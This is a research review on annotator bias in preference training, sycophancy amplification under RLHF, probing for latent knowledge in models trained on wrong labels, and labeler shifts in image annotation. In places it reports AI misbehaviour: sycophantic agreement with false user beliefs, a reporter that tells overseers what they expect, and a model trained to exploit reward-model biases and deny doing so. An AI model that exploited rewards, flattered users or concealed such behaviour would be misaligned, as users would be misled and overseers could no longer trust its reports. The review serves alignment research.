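The votes don't determine how much of the shared preference the policy learns and how much the bias parameters learn, so the split depends on which learns faster. Ferrara and colleagues gave the bias parameters a much higher learning rate. In one test on the 0.5B model, they quadrupled the policy's learning rate, and the policy learned part of the bias before the bias parameters could. The share of the shift removed fell from 93% to 72% for woman-coded names and from 84% to 55% for black-coded ones, even though the bias parameter for woman-coded names settled at nearly the same value.

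Policies trained with a single bias parameter for the whole pool had signature rates within about 0.01 of those trained with a shared average plus a separate deviation for each annotator, as expected if the policy cannot respond to who cast each vote. The deviations were still useful for describing the annotators, since the estimated biases had correlations of 0.95 and 0.98 with the planted ones. For the class of annotators that leaned against black-coded names, the single parameter predicted new votes no better than chance, while the separate estimates did about as well as the true biases.

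Giving each annotator a free parameter with no shared average can fail, because each parameter is fitted only to one person's votes. With the real annotators described below, 227 free parameters removed only 17% of the shift toward longer answers. Assigning votes to annotators at random removed almost the same amount, 16%, so the failure did not depend on who had voted.

BA-DPO removed less of the bias toward black-coded names in the 0.5B model because the classes disagreed. Their average bias was 1.13, but opposing votes partly cancelled out, so the single parameter settled between 0.62 and 0.68 and some of the bias stayed in the policy.

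### Why methods for disagreement fell short

Group-DRO, one of several methods for handling annotators with different preferences, gives more weight to whichever group of annotators the model currently predicts worst. When Ferrara and colleagues applied it with the three classes as groups, it removed only 4 to 18% of the shift. If every group favours woman-coded names, giving one group more weight still leaves votes that favour them.

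EM-DPO sorts annotators into types by how they vote and trains a policy for each type. A further step mixes the policies. EM-DPO failed to separate the planted classes, placing 54 to 58 of the 60 annotators in one type. The mixture still chose woman-coded names 92% of the time. It removed 61% of the shift toward black-coded names, but only because one of its policies had the opposite bias, so a user would get one bias or the other depending on which policy generated the response.

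Other methods give less weight to individual votes that seem wrong. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tests several of these by flipping simulated votes, either at random or mostly in comparisons where an irrelevant feature has a high value. When the features followed a normal distribution, the concentrated flips had a similar effect to random ones and did not shift the estimated preference toward the irrelevant feature. Such flips make some votes less reliable without consistently favouring one side. When the features were skewed, the concentrated flips did more damage, and the paper's own weighting method had the lowest error.

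The paper also finds that no method can undo flipped labels between responses of similar quality. An annotator's modest preference for length or a name mostly affects these comparisons, and the resulting votes are hard to identify as errors because they look like ordinary close decisions.

BA-DPO likewise does not correct for undeclared attributes. When Ferrara and colleagues declared only the gender-coded attribute in the 0.5B model, the policy still used black-coded names 98.6% of the time. The correction also removed only 28% of the shift toward woman-coded names, because the policy concentrated on names that were both black-coded and woman-coded.

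The simulated votes also suit the method unusually well. They follow the exact formula BA-DPO assumes, with a fixed bonus for each attribute, and the attribute appears in one line at the end of the response. The experiment shows that models trained with DPO learn a shared bias of this form and that the correction can detect it. It is weaker evidence about people whose taste for an attribute changes with the question.

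### Real annotators and longer answers

Ferrara and colleagues ran a test in which the votes need not fit that formula, using MultiPref, a dataset that records which annotator cast each vote. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), each of MultiPref's 10,461 comparisons received two judgments from experts with a relevant graduate degree and two from ordinary crowdworkers. After removing ties, Ferrara and colleagues had 30,847 judgments from 227 annotators. The true bias in these judgments is unknown, so the test can measure how far a model moves but not how far it should have moved.

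In 58.7% of the judgments, one response had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other. The longer response won 73% of these judgments, a log-odds of 0.99. DPO lengthened the 0.5B model's average answer from 289 to 385 tokens and the 8B model's from 310 to 378.

BA-DPO removed about half of this increase in both models. The bias parameter settled at about 0.8 in the smaller model and 0.7 in the larger one. Both values are below 0.99, which would be correct only if bias caused every extra win for the longer response.

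R-DPO, an older method that penalises length directly, removed 77 to 89% of the increase but overcorrected, so its implicit reward tended to favour the shorter response in a pair. At its published strength, the penalty shortened the 0.5B model's answers to 138 tokens but raised the share that used markdown (markup for headings, lists and bold text) to 70%, from 62% under DPO. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports a similar result from reinforcement learning, where a length penalty shortened responses but made the model overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions.

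### The held-out gap

Annotators favoured markdown about as strongly as length. When only one response used it, that response won with log-odds of 0.98. But DPO barely changed how often the models used markdown. After adjusting for length, the rate rose from 58.3% to 61.8% at 0.5B, well within the variation between training runs, and from 56.0% to 56.7% at 8B. Judging by the generated answers alone, the models seemed to have learned little or nothing from this preference.

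Ferrara and colleagues then checked how well each model's implicit reward predicted votes that it had not seen in training. They define the held-out gap as

accuracy on pairs that differ in the attribute − accuracy on pairs that do not.

A model that has learned that annotators favour markdown can use this to predict their votes only when just one of the two responses has markdown. After DPO, the gap was 6.6 percentage points in the 0.5B model and 6.7 in the 8B model. BA-DPO reduced it to almost zero in the smaller model and to about 3.3 points in the larger one.

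A bias like this can show up in the implicit reward but not in generated answers, because the implicit reward depends on how much training changed the probability of a response, even if that response remains very unlikely. Suppose training triples the probability of a response with markdown, from one in a thousand to three in a thousand, and leaves the probability of the plain version unchanged. The implicit reward is then higher for the markdown version, but almost nobody who samples a few answers would notice. The bias could still matter later, for instance if a developer trained the model harder or used its implicit reward to rank responses.

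For length, the gap at 0.5B was 12.6 points after DPO and close to zero after BA-DPO. In a related set of runs, the implicit reward after DPO predicted 64% of votes when the responses differed in length and 52% when they did not. After BA-DPO with a single parameter, these accuracies were about 53% and 52%. This small model had apparently learned little about the annotators' choices beyond their preference for length, so a gap near zero meant it was close to guessing in both cases.

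A model can also have a positive gap without being biased. If responses that differ in length also tend to differ more in quality, their comparisons will be easier to predict, even for a model that ignores length. On real data, the measure is most informative when researchers compare models on the same pairs.

### How a small reward gap changes behaviour

Training can turn a modest preference into a near-certain behaviour. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives a formula for the size of this change when training maximises reward but penalises the policy for moving away from its starting point. The optimal policy multiplies each response's original probability by e^(r/β), where r is the response's reward and β is the strength of the penalty, and rescales the results to sum to one. This use of β follows DPO, whereas the paper uses β for the inverse.

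Let g be 1 for responses that show some behaviour, such as being long, and 0 for the rest. For any prompt,

change in the rate of the behaviour = Cov(g, e^(r/β)) / E[e^(r/β)],

where both the covariance and the average are taken over the starting model's responses. The behaviour becomes more common exactly when the responses that show it tend to have higher values of e^(r/β).

Suppose the starting model gives long and short answers equally often, a long answer has a reward of 1 and a short one 0, and β is 0.5. The values of e^(r/β) are then e² ≈ 7.4 and 1, with an average of 4.2 and a covariance with length of 1.6. Dividing the covariance by the average gives 0.38, so the rate of long answers rises from 50% to 88%, or from even odds to 7.4 to 1.

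A reward gap of 1 means that annotators choose the long answer 73% of the time, or with odds of 2.7 to 1. If the policy starts with even odds, its odds after training are the annotators' odds raised to the power 1/β. A β of 0.5 squares the annotators' odds. The signature experiment used a β of 0.1, which raises them to the tenth power and would give about 22,000 to 1. DPO did not reach those odds in the experiment, but its implicit reward of 0.33 still produced odds of about 27 to 1.

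The effect also depends on how common the behaviour was in the starting model. If that model gives long answers only 1% of the time, the same reward gap and penalty raise the rate to about 7%, a change of 6 percentage points instead of 38. Shapira and colleagues infer that a model that is confident of the facts regardless of what the user believes will become only slightly more sycophantic.

When the penalty is strong, the direction of the change depends only on which group of responses has the higher average reward. With a weaker penalty, a few responses with very high rewards can reverse that direction. Suppose that every agreeing answer has a reward of 1, while 99% of corrections have a reward of 0 and the other 1% have a reward of 5, so the average reward is 1 for agreement and 0.05 for corrections. Starting from even odds, a β of 1 raises the rate of agreement slightly, to 52%, but a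 β of 0.5 lowers it to about 3%, because the policy concentrates on the few corrections with a reward of 5.

### Tracing the reward gap to annotators

Shapira and colleagues next asked when annotators' votes create such a gap. They focus on prompts in which the user holds a false belief, and split the possible responses into those that agree and those that correct the user. Their measure of labeler bias for a prompt is

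B = average of log [P(agreeing response wins) / P(correcting response wins)],

taken over pairs with one response of each type, drawn from the starting model. If the votes follow the Bradley-Terry model and the reward model has unlimited data and capacity, B equals the difference in average reward between agreeing and correcting responses. In the signature experiment, the log-odds of 0.95 and 0.70 between identical responses play much the same role.

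B can be negative even when annotators usually pick the agreeing response. Suppose that response wins 60% of the votes in nine pairs out of ten but only 1% in the tenth, perhaps because its advice is obviously dangerous. It wins 54% of the votes overall, but its average log-odds of winning is about −0.1. To fit the votes in the tenth pair, the reward model must give the agreeing response a much lower reward than the other response, and this large gap outweighs the small gaps in the other nine pairs.

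Real votes rarely fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so Shapira and colleagues also give a condition that allows for error. If all the relevant probabilities, true and predicted, lie between 10% and 90%, and the reward model's predictions are wrong by two percentage points on average, a B above about 0.22 still guarantees that agreement has the higher average reward, but a smaller positive B does not. They also construct a case with larger errors in which B is about 0.32 but corrections have the higher average reward.

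Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why annotators might favour agreement. Annotators may think an agreeable answer is kinder to the user, or they may share the user's false belief. If the second reason matters, bias should be worse when the same people write the prompts and judge the answers, but Shapira and colleagues have not tested this.

### Planting beliefs in the prompts

Their experiments plant a user's belief instead of an annotator's bias. Some prompts contain a question followed by a suggested wrong answer, such as that muscle can turn into fat if you stop exercising. In others, the user challenges the model's first answer and asks whether it is sure. The experiments use existing public reward models with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, trained on human comparisons.

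For each prompt, Shapira and colleagues generated 64 responses that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored all 128 with three reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, and this share was similar for all three models.

They then took a different language model, sampled N responses to each prompt, and kept the one with the highest reward. As N grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic on prompts where the reward model had favoured agreement, and less sycophantic on the others. This fits the theory, which has a version of the covariance formula for this kind of selection. The test is limited because the same reward model both sorted the prompts and selected the answers, but it does show that a reward gap measured on one model's responses can predict how selection changes another's.

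The 30 to 40% figure is also uncertain. The agreeing and correcting responses came from different instructions, so they may have differed in tone or confidence as well as agreement. Shapira and colleagues did not control for length either. Some prompts hardly involve a false belief, such as one where the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue. The researchers also did not measure B in the votes used to train these reward models, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gap came from annotators.

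Their proposed remedy subtracts a penalty λ from the reward of any response that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement is

λ = β log (m₁ / m₀),

where m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^(r/β) over agreeing and correcting responses, and the penalty is zero if m₁ is smaller. In an example with even starting odds, a reward gap of 1 and a β of 0.5, λ is 0.5 × log 7.4, or 1, which removes the gap and restores even odds. In the example with a few excellent corrections, a β of 1 calls for a penalty of only about 0.09, and a β of 0.5 calls for none.

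Shapira and colleagues prove that this changes the trained policy as little as possible, but they did not train a model with it. Computing a separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation, so they also derive a single penalty that keeps average agreement at its starting level. Both versions need a reliable way to detect agreement, and a model may learn to produce responses that flatter the user without triggering the detector.

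The penalty is meant to preserve the starting model's behaviour, including any existing bias, as BA-DPO does by default. If an attribute has an obvious fair rate, a developer can target that rate instead. Ferrara and colleagues used the 0.5B policies that DPO had biased to answer new prompts, then changed the signatures to make counterfactual pairs. They trained on these pairs with a fixed value in place of the bias parameter. The value from the formula left the rates for both name groups near 75%, but a calibrated value brought both close to 50% without any new votes.

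### From output probabilities to hidden layers

All these measurements concern rewards, probabilities or generated text. Ferrara and colleagues did not examine their models' activations, so the experiments don't show whether DPO created a new feature for the favoured names or reused existing ones. Reuse is plausible because the reference models could already produce all the names.

The researchers updated every weight in the 0.5B model but trained the 8B model with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and adds a restricted update to each layer. On the 0.5B model, LoRA had almost the same effect as full training, with 95% woman-coded and 99% black-coded names. This suggests that a restricted update is enough for a model to learn the bias. But the updates covered layers throughout the network, so the result does not show where in the network the bias was learned.

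The signature data would suit a study of activations because its counterfactual pairs differ only in the name. Researchers could also compare three versions of one network: the reference model, before preference training; the DPO model, trained on the biased votes; and the BA-DPO model, trained on the same votes with most of the bias removed. This could help separate the effect of the annotators' bias from the ordinary effects of preference training.

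## Models trained on systematically wrong answers and what they still represent

A model that gives a biased answer could still encode the right one in its hidden layers, where a probe might find it. To test this, researchers need questions with definite right answers, such as sums, and labels that are wrong in a known way.

### The human simulator

Christiano, Cotra and Xu of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on AI safety theory, described the underlying problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021). Latent knowledge is information that a network encodes but its answers do not reflect. Their main example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts in detail what will happen there, while the people overseeing it can only watch a camera feed. To find out what the AI knows, these people train a reporter, an added part of the network that answers questions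 such as whether the diamond is still there. They use their own answers as the training labels.

The reporter could learn to do this in two ways. A direct translator reads the answer from the network's representation of the vault, while a human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the camera feed. If a thief takes the diamond and leaves a photograph of it in front of the camera, the translator reports that the diamond is gone and the simulator reports that it is there.

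Human labels cannot ensure that training produces a translator, a reporter that states what the model represents, rather than a simulator, which predicts what a person would answer. Suppose people label 10,000 recordings and a photograph placed in front of the camera fools them in 300. The translator's answers conflict with those 300 labels and the simulator's match all 10,000, so training favours the simulator. If the 300 errors were random, they would favour neither reporter, because neither could predict them. Even if the developers could find and remove every recording that fooled people, the two reporters would give the same answers on the rest, and the outcome would depend on which was easier to learn. Christiano, Cotra and Xu examine a series of training methods meant to favour the translator, and for each they describe a case in which training could still produce the simulator.

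A reward model that predicts annotators' votes, including their preference for longer answers, is already a simple human simulator. But a simulator may also need to represent the truth. To predict what a security camera will show during a theft, an AI has to keep track of the thief, and a model that predicts people's arithmetic mistakes might first compute the correct answer.

### How far strong models copy weak labels

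In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI studied how training on flawed labels affects a model's outputs. They used a small language model in place of fallible people to label new examples, then trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. If the larger model only learned to imitate the small one, it would be no more accurate.

They measured the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

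(student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher),

where the ceiling is the accuracy of the same large model after training on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half the gap. On standard language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its teacher was a model at the level of GPT-2. An extra loss term that let the student stay confident when it disagreed with the teacher raised this to nearly 80%. On preference judgments for training a ChatGPT reward model, students recovered only about 10% by default.

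The student can outperform its teacher because it already has useful features from pretraining and because many of the teacher's mistakes follow no pattern that the student readily learns. The OpenAI researchers point out that future models may find human errors easier to imitate than a small model's, since they will have been trained on a great deal of text about how people behave. Their experiment may therefore understate how much a model copies human annotators' errors.

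Later work supports the idea that the type of error matters. Goel, Strüber and colleagues, in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), found that strong students gained more from weak teachers whose mistakes were less like their own. They also found that models' mistakes become more alike as models become more capable, which would leave students able to correct fewer of their teachers' mistakes.

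### Searching for truth without labels

A student model that copies its teacher's errors might still encode the right answers. But a probe trained on unreliable labels could learn the same errors. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed finding the right answers in the model's activations without labels.

Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. The researchers write each question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and record the model's activations for both versions. They subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No", so that the probe cannot just detect which word comes last. They then train a linear probe that gives the two versions probabilities p₁ and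 p₂ of being true, by minimising the average of

[p₁ − (1 − p₂)]² + min(p₁, p₂)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could make it zero by always outputting 0.5, but the second term would then be 0.25. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the total is 0.01.

Swapping true and false throughout leaves this loss unchanged, much as an annotator's behaviour can fit two opposite explanations of what the annotator wants. To evaluate the probe, Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment of true and false gave the higher accuracy. Averaged over five models, the probe was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after an adjustment that balanced the two options. A probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7%.

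"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" reports a test in which wrongly answered questions were put at the start of the prompt to mislead the models. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of the CCS probe, which is trained on the model's activations without labels, rose slightly from 82.1% to 83.8%. Most of the other models were not misled, so the test provides little evidence about them. The test changed only the prompt, whereas training on biased labels changes the model's weights.

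A deeper problem with using consistency to find the truth is that false beliefs can be consistent too. Someone who wrongly believes that the diamond is in the vault will also deny that it is missing, so a human simulator's answers can satisfy the CCS loss as well as true answers do.

### Alice and Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when "Bob" appeared. They built 12 datasets of questions with two possible answers, each with a correct set of labels and a systematically wrong one. Fine-tuning eight language models separately on each dataset produced 96 "quirky" models with between 410 million and 12 billion parameters.

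Bob's errors follow plausible rules. When checking addition problems, he accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high. He thinks a city is in the northern hemisphere if it is east of Greenwich, and a review is positive if it contains any word from a list of positive words. In one dataset, which asks whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, he chooses "contradict" whenever the second sentence contains a negation such as "not" or "never". This rule comes from a pattern that earlier researchers had found in real annotators' work.

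In the main test, the researchers run a quirky model on prompts with Alice and train a probe on one layer's activations to predict her answers. They then apply the probe, without retraining it, to activations from prompts with Bob, where the model tends to give his wrong answers. A probe that tracks the truth and one that tracks what the model is about to output give the same answers on Alice's prompts, but different answers when the model repeats Bob's errors.

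The researchers scored each probe by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen true example above a randomly chosen false one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. They then calculated the share of the gap that the probe recovered, much as in the weak-to-strong experiments:

(probe's AUC − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The ceiling for recovery is the score of a last-layer probe trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts, and the floor is the score of a last-layer probe trained on Bob's wrong labels in his prompts. Both are scored against the truth. A recovery of 0 means that the tested probe is no more accurate than Bob, and 1 means that it is as accurate as Alice.

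The best type of probe recovered 89% of the gap. In a harder version, the researchers trained probes only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best type then had an average AUC of 0.79, recovering 75% of the gap between the floor of 0.53 and the ceiling of 0.87. This version matters for annotator bias because people can often check easy answers but not hard ones.

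Recovery varied between datasets. The best type of probe recovered 86% on the sentence pairs but only 40% on science questions. On two datasets, about regional capitals and book authors, the models barely learned Bob's errors, so the floor and ceiling were almost equal and the recovery figures were meaningless.

Probes trained on Alice's prompts transferred best to Bob's prompts in the middle layers. Early layers held little information about the answers, and in late layers the probes sometimes predicted Bob's output instead of the correct answer. The late layers still encoded the correct answer, however. When Mallen and colleagues trained a new probe on correct labels in Bob's prompts, it reached an AUC of 0.862 at the last layer, almost the same as the 0.867 for Alice.

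CCS did worse than the supervised probes. It recovered 54% of the gap in the harder test when trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when trained on all the prompts without labels, which was its original purpose. However, when it had worked well on Alice's answers, it rarely switched to Bob's.

### An error with no switch

Mallen and colleagues train a model to give wrong answers when the prompt names Bob and right answers when it names Alice. Because the model must still answer correctly for Alice, training encourages it to retain the right answers. If all the annotators share a bias, no prompt comes with Alice's labels, and the training loss no longer requires the right answer anywhere. Real datasets sometimes contain a weak cue to who is labeling, such as specialist questions that suggest a doctor is judging, but a bias that everyone shares on every topic has no such cue. Mallen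 and colleagues acknowledge that a model might always rely on a process that does not track the truth, and leave that case to future work.

The missing switch also affects detection. One detector learned what the probes' outputs normally look like across all layers on Alice's easy questions, then flagged prompts that looked unusual. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUC of about 0.95. With a shared bias, the developer would have no examples of normal, unbiased processing to train the detector on.

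Light training is probably not the main reason the quirky models kept the truth. Most of the experiments used LoRA, a restricted form of fine-tuning, but updating all the weights instead lowered average recovery across probing methods only from 56% to 53%. The fully fine-tuned models were still trained on Alice's correct labels, however. Varying the wording of the prompts made more difference. In one model, Mistral 7B, it lowered average recovery from 63% to 41%.

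In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) trained two copies of each of five models, one only on correct answers and the other only on plausible wrong ones. In four of the five, a probe could distinguish the two copies' activations perfectly within the first three layers. But LoRA training left an easily detectable mark on the activations whatever the answers were, and the probe's accuracy fell to near chance when she paraphrased the questions. The experiment shows that training on wrong answers changes activations, but Zolfaghari makes clear that it was not designed to test whether the model still represents the right answers.

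A training study in Laubrock (2026), *Represented but misread*, comes closer to the case of a shared bias. He fine-tuned a base model, OLMo 2 7B, on 20,000 ordinary conversations and about 2,000 judgments of whether a person or an AI wrote a German news text. One version received correct labels. Another received labels based on the stereotype that formal writing comes from AI, which were correct only half the time. A third received random labels. Nothing in the prompt indicated when the labels were wrong.

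The table shows how well each version's answers separated AI texts from human ones, with Laubrock's sensitivity scores converted to approximate AUCs.

| Test texts | Correct labels | Stereotyped labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| New texts like those in training | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Local newspaper articles | 0.94 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Textbook summaries | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Short chat messages | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.44 |

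Training on labels that followed the stereotype left the model's answers near chance on new texts like those in training. On textbook summaries, its answers were better than after training on random labels, because the AI summaries really were more formal. On newspaper articles, where the human texts were more formal, its answers were worse, though this difference could have been due to chance.

The bottom row shows that a model can learn a systematic error even from correct labels. The model trained on correct labels did worse than chance on chat messages, because the features that marked AI writing in the news did not mark it the same way there.

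A language model has separate activations for each token of a prompt, so Laubrock could examine the text apart from the question that followed it. He found that probes on the text's own tokens changed little with training. The labels mainly changed how the model used that information in its answer. This is direct evidence that information can survive training on wrong labels with no switch, but the information in this task was easy to preserve. A simple classifier that used only word frequencies separated the newspaper articles and the textbook summaries almost perfectly. A probe will therefore probably succeed on any network that still encodes the words, whereas a network has to compute the right answer to a sum. The study also used LoRA and only one pass through the data, so it provides little evidence about long training on biased labels.

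When the readout stops using a feature, the loss no longer pushes that feature in either direction, so brief fine-tuning is unlikely to erase it. Longer training might overwrite it as the network reuses its weights for something else, but none of these experiments shows how long that would take.

Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026), in *Split Personality Training*, studied a larger, 70-billion-parameter model whose developers had trained it to exploit made-up biases in a reward model and to deny doing so. When asked to review its own answers, it never reported this behaviour. The researchers then trained an add-on, active only during the review, to report honestly. With it, the model flagged 96.6% of the answers that exploited a bias, while an ordinary version of the same model flagged 46.1%. Some of the reviews named the made-up bias.

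This success may come partly from the add-on changing the activations as the model reprocesses its answer. When Dietz and colleagues switched it on only after the answer, so that it left those activations unchanged, overall accuracy fell from 96% to between 85% and 87%. The model had also learned about the biases and been trained to hide them, whereas a model that picks up an annotator's preference for longer answers may never represent it as a bias.

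### Reading the scores before the activations

Even when a probe is more accurate than a model's answers, the model's knowledge may not have been hidden. The answer is usually the option with the highest score, and the scores may contain more information. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, tested this by giving small language models 1,200 logical conclusions to check, half of them valid.

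The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, always answered yes, so it was right exactly half the time. A probe on its hidden layers reached an AUC of 0.964, compared with 0.887 for the model's own yes-no margin, the score for "yes" minus the score for "no". Valid conclusions tended to have larger margins than invalid ones, but every margin was above zero, which is why the model always answered yes. Raising the cutoff increased accuracy to 81% without using the hidden layers.

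In a model with 8 billion parameters, the probe reached 0.989 and the margin 0.980, so the probe's advantage shrank to less than 0.01. The gap did not shrink this way on every task. When the smallest model had to follow two or three moves on a grid, the probe reached 0.704 and the margin 0.587. With four to six moves, both were close to chance, which suggests that the model had not computed the answer.

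Earlier studies had reported larger gaps. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), choosing among a model's answers with a probe raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points for some kinds of error, including cases where the model had no preference for the correct answer. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) found that probes could often recover the first digit of the right sum when the model got it wrong, but cautioned that this may not reflect a clean representation of the answer.

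Villuri and colleagues found another explanation for some results of this kind. When their models wrote free-form answers, a classifier using ten visible features, such as length and formatting, predicted correctness about as well as a probe, and sometimes better. They did not rerun the earlier experiments, so their finding does not refute those results. But a probe's success shows hidden knowledge only if the probe predicts correctness better than both the visible text and the output scores do.

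None of their models had learned from deliberately wrong labels. A misplaced cutoff cannot explain the quirky models, because AUC depends only on how a model ranks the examples, not on where the cutoff is. In Bob's prompts, the floor averaged an AUC of 0.53 on hard questions, and Mallen and colleagues report similar results from the models' own outputs instead of a last-layer probe. Training on Bob's labels had changed the ranking itself, as had training on the stereotyped labels in Laubrock's study, where the answers had an AUC of 0.53 on news texts. A developer could correct a misplaced cutoff by changing one number, but would need other information to recover the right answers from these models.

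A probe can also learn a cue that only correlates with truth. Laubrock trained one on simple statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is in India", and tested it on negated ones, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China". In Apertus, an 8-billion-parameter base model, the probe ranked most true negated statements below false ones. It had apparently learned whether the city and country went together, and ignored the "not". A second probe, trained on negated statements, separated the true ones from the false ones perfectly, so the model did encode their truth. A probe that works on every question people can check may therefore still rely on a cue that gives wrong answers on questions they can't.

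Apertus's answers to the negated statements were also worse than chance, and ordinary fine-tuning corrected them. To find where the correction came from, Laubrock copied activations from the fine-tuned model into the base model, one layer at a time. Copying only the activations for the statement's tokens transferred at most 23% of the improvement in Apertus, but up to 82% in OLMo 2. Fine-tuning had substantially changed how OLMo 2 represented the statement, while in Apertus most of the change was in the tokens after it, where the model forms its answer. Ordinary fine-tuning can therefore bias a score by changing either how a model represents a statement or how it forms its answer.

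## Human-placed points and the shifts that networks learn from them

When people mark positions in images, their errors have a direction as well as a size. Researchers can measure an annotator's average shift in pixels, then check whether the predictions of a network trained on that annotator's marks have the same shift. They can do this without deliberately adding errors to the labels, but they need a reference to measure the shift against.

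### From a click to a training target

Software has to convert a click before a network can learn from it, and the conversion can add a systematic error of its own. The simplest target is the click's two coordinates. In a heatmap, as Yu and Tao (2020), in *Heatmap Regression via Randomized Rounding*, describe it, a cell at distance d from the click has the value

e^(−d² / 2σ²),

where σ sets the width of the bump. Another option is a mask, such as a small white disc centred on the click in an otherwise black image. The network learns to output the probability that each pixel belongs to the disc.

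A network trained on heatmaps or masks learns the average of the target images, just as a network trained on coordinates learns the mean click. Random errors blur this average but don't shift its centre.

Software then converts the output image back into a position, using either the highest peak or the weighted centre. The choice matters when annotators disagree widely. If 70% of annotators click one spot and 30% click a spot six cells to the right, bumps with a σ of 1.5 cells average to a heatmap with two peaks. The highest peak is at the majority's spot, but the weighted centre is 1.8 cells to the right of it, where nobody clicked. When the two spots are less than a cell apart, the bumps merge and both methods give roughly the mean.

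Rounding is another source of error. Heatmaps are usually coarser than the images, often with one cell for every four pixels in each direction, and many programs round each click to a whole cell to save computation. Yu and Tao show that this shifts points by an average of 0.5 − t cells, where t is the fraction at which the program starts rounding up. Ordinary rounding (t = 0.5) causes no average shift, but always rounding down (t = 1) moves points toward the top left by half a cell on average, or two image pixels if each cell is four pixels wide.

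These results assume that a cell's number is the position of its centre. In other software, pixel 12 covers everything from 12 to 13, so its centre is at 12.5. *U-Net based particle localization in granular experiments* (Puthalath, Schröter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a point at (12.4, 12.6), which lies in pixel 12 in both directions. Rounding turns 12.6 into 13 and selects the next pixel, whose centre is 0.9 pixels from the point. Taking the floor (dropping the decimals) selects the correct pixel, whose centre is 0.1 pixels away. With this numbering, rounding shifts points by half a pixel on average, and the floor causes no average shift. Whether an operation is safe therefore depends on how the software numbers its pixels.

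The annotation tool can introduce errors even earlier. Puthalath and colleagues' annotators used ImageJ, a program for analysing scientific images, which reported whole and half-pixel coordinates too often because it snaps nearby values to them. For example, it might record a point at 11.98 as 12. The error is only 0.02 pixels, but rounding down then gives pixel 12 instead of pixel 11, which moves the centre of the mask by a whole pixel. The researchers avoided this by shading each pixel at the edge of a disc according to how much of that pixel the disc covers, which let them centre a disc anywhere.

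Yu and Tao still round each coordinate to a whole cell, but they choose between the two nearest cells at random. A coordinate of 12.3 becomes 13 in 30% of cases and 12 in the rest, so its average is still 12.3. This turns a fixed error into a random one, which averages out over training. To recover the fraction, the software has to combine several cells of the output. On WFLW, a dataset of face photographs, using only the strongest cell gave an average error of 6.45% of the distance between the eyes, and combining the four strongest reduced it to 4.68%.

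An annotator who can click only on whole pixels faces the same choice. If the true point is at 10.3, clicking pixel 10 70% of the time and pixel 11 30% of the time would preserve the fraction on average. Always choosing the pixel on the left has the same effect as rounding down. Yu and Tao expect this to matter mostly for networks that work at high resolution, because coarse heatmaps add larger errors. They suggest using a diverse group of annotators.

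### Networks that copied their labelers' direction

Puthalath and colleagues wanted to track about 450 magnetic balls filmed in a drop tower, where experiments are nearly weightless for a few seconds. Each ball is about 38 pixels wide in the images, but the balls overlap and the lighting is uneven, so conventional image processing failed. People drew circles around every ball they could find in 29 images. The researchers used 20 of these for training, 7 for validation and 2 for testing.

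To study the annotators, the researchers had several people mark the same images. They grouped the marks that belonged to the same ball, kept the balls that everyone had found, and calculated the mean marked position of each. For each person and image, they then averaged the vectors from these mean positions to the person's own marks.

Some labelers deviated in a consistent direction. The first labeler's average deviation fell in the same quadrant on all three images, and the second labeler's fell in the opposite quadrant on all four. Another labeler's direction changed from image to image. The deviations were at most about 0.7 pixels horizontally or vertically, less than 2% of a ball's width. Rounding with the wrong pixel numbering would cause a shift of similar size.

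The first labeler marked 13 of the training images and the second marked the other 7. The researchers made one network from each set, and each network's predictions on the test images were shifted in the same direction as its labeler's marks. The paper's main text describes these networks as trained on one person's images, but a figure caption calls them fine-tuned, so they may have started from a model already trained on both people's marks.

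The researchers trained their final model on all 20 images, then fine-tuned it on two further images labeled with the mean positions of ten people's marks. They tested this model and the two single-labeler models against the mean positions of eight people's marks on the test images. The average error was 1.35 pixels for the final model, and 1.38 and 1.44 pixels for the single-labeler models.

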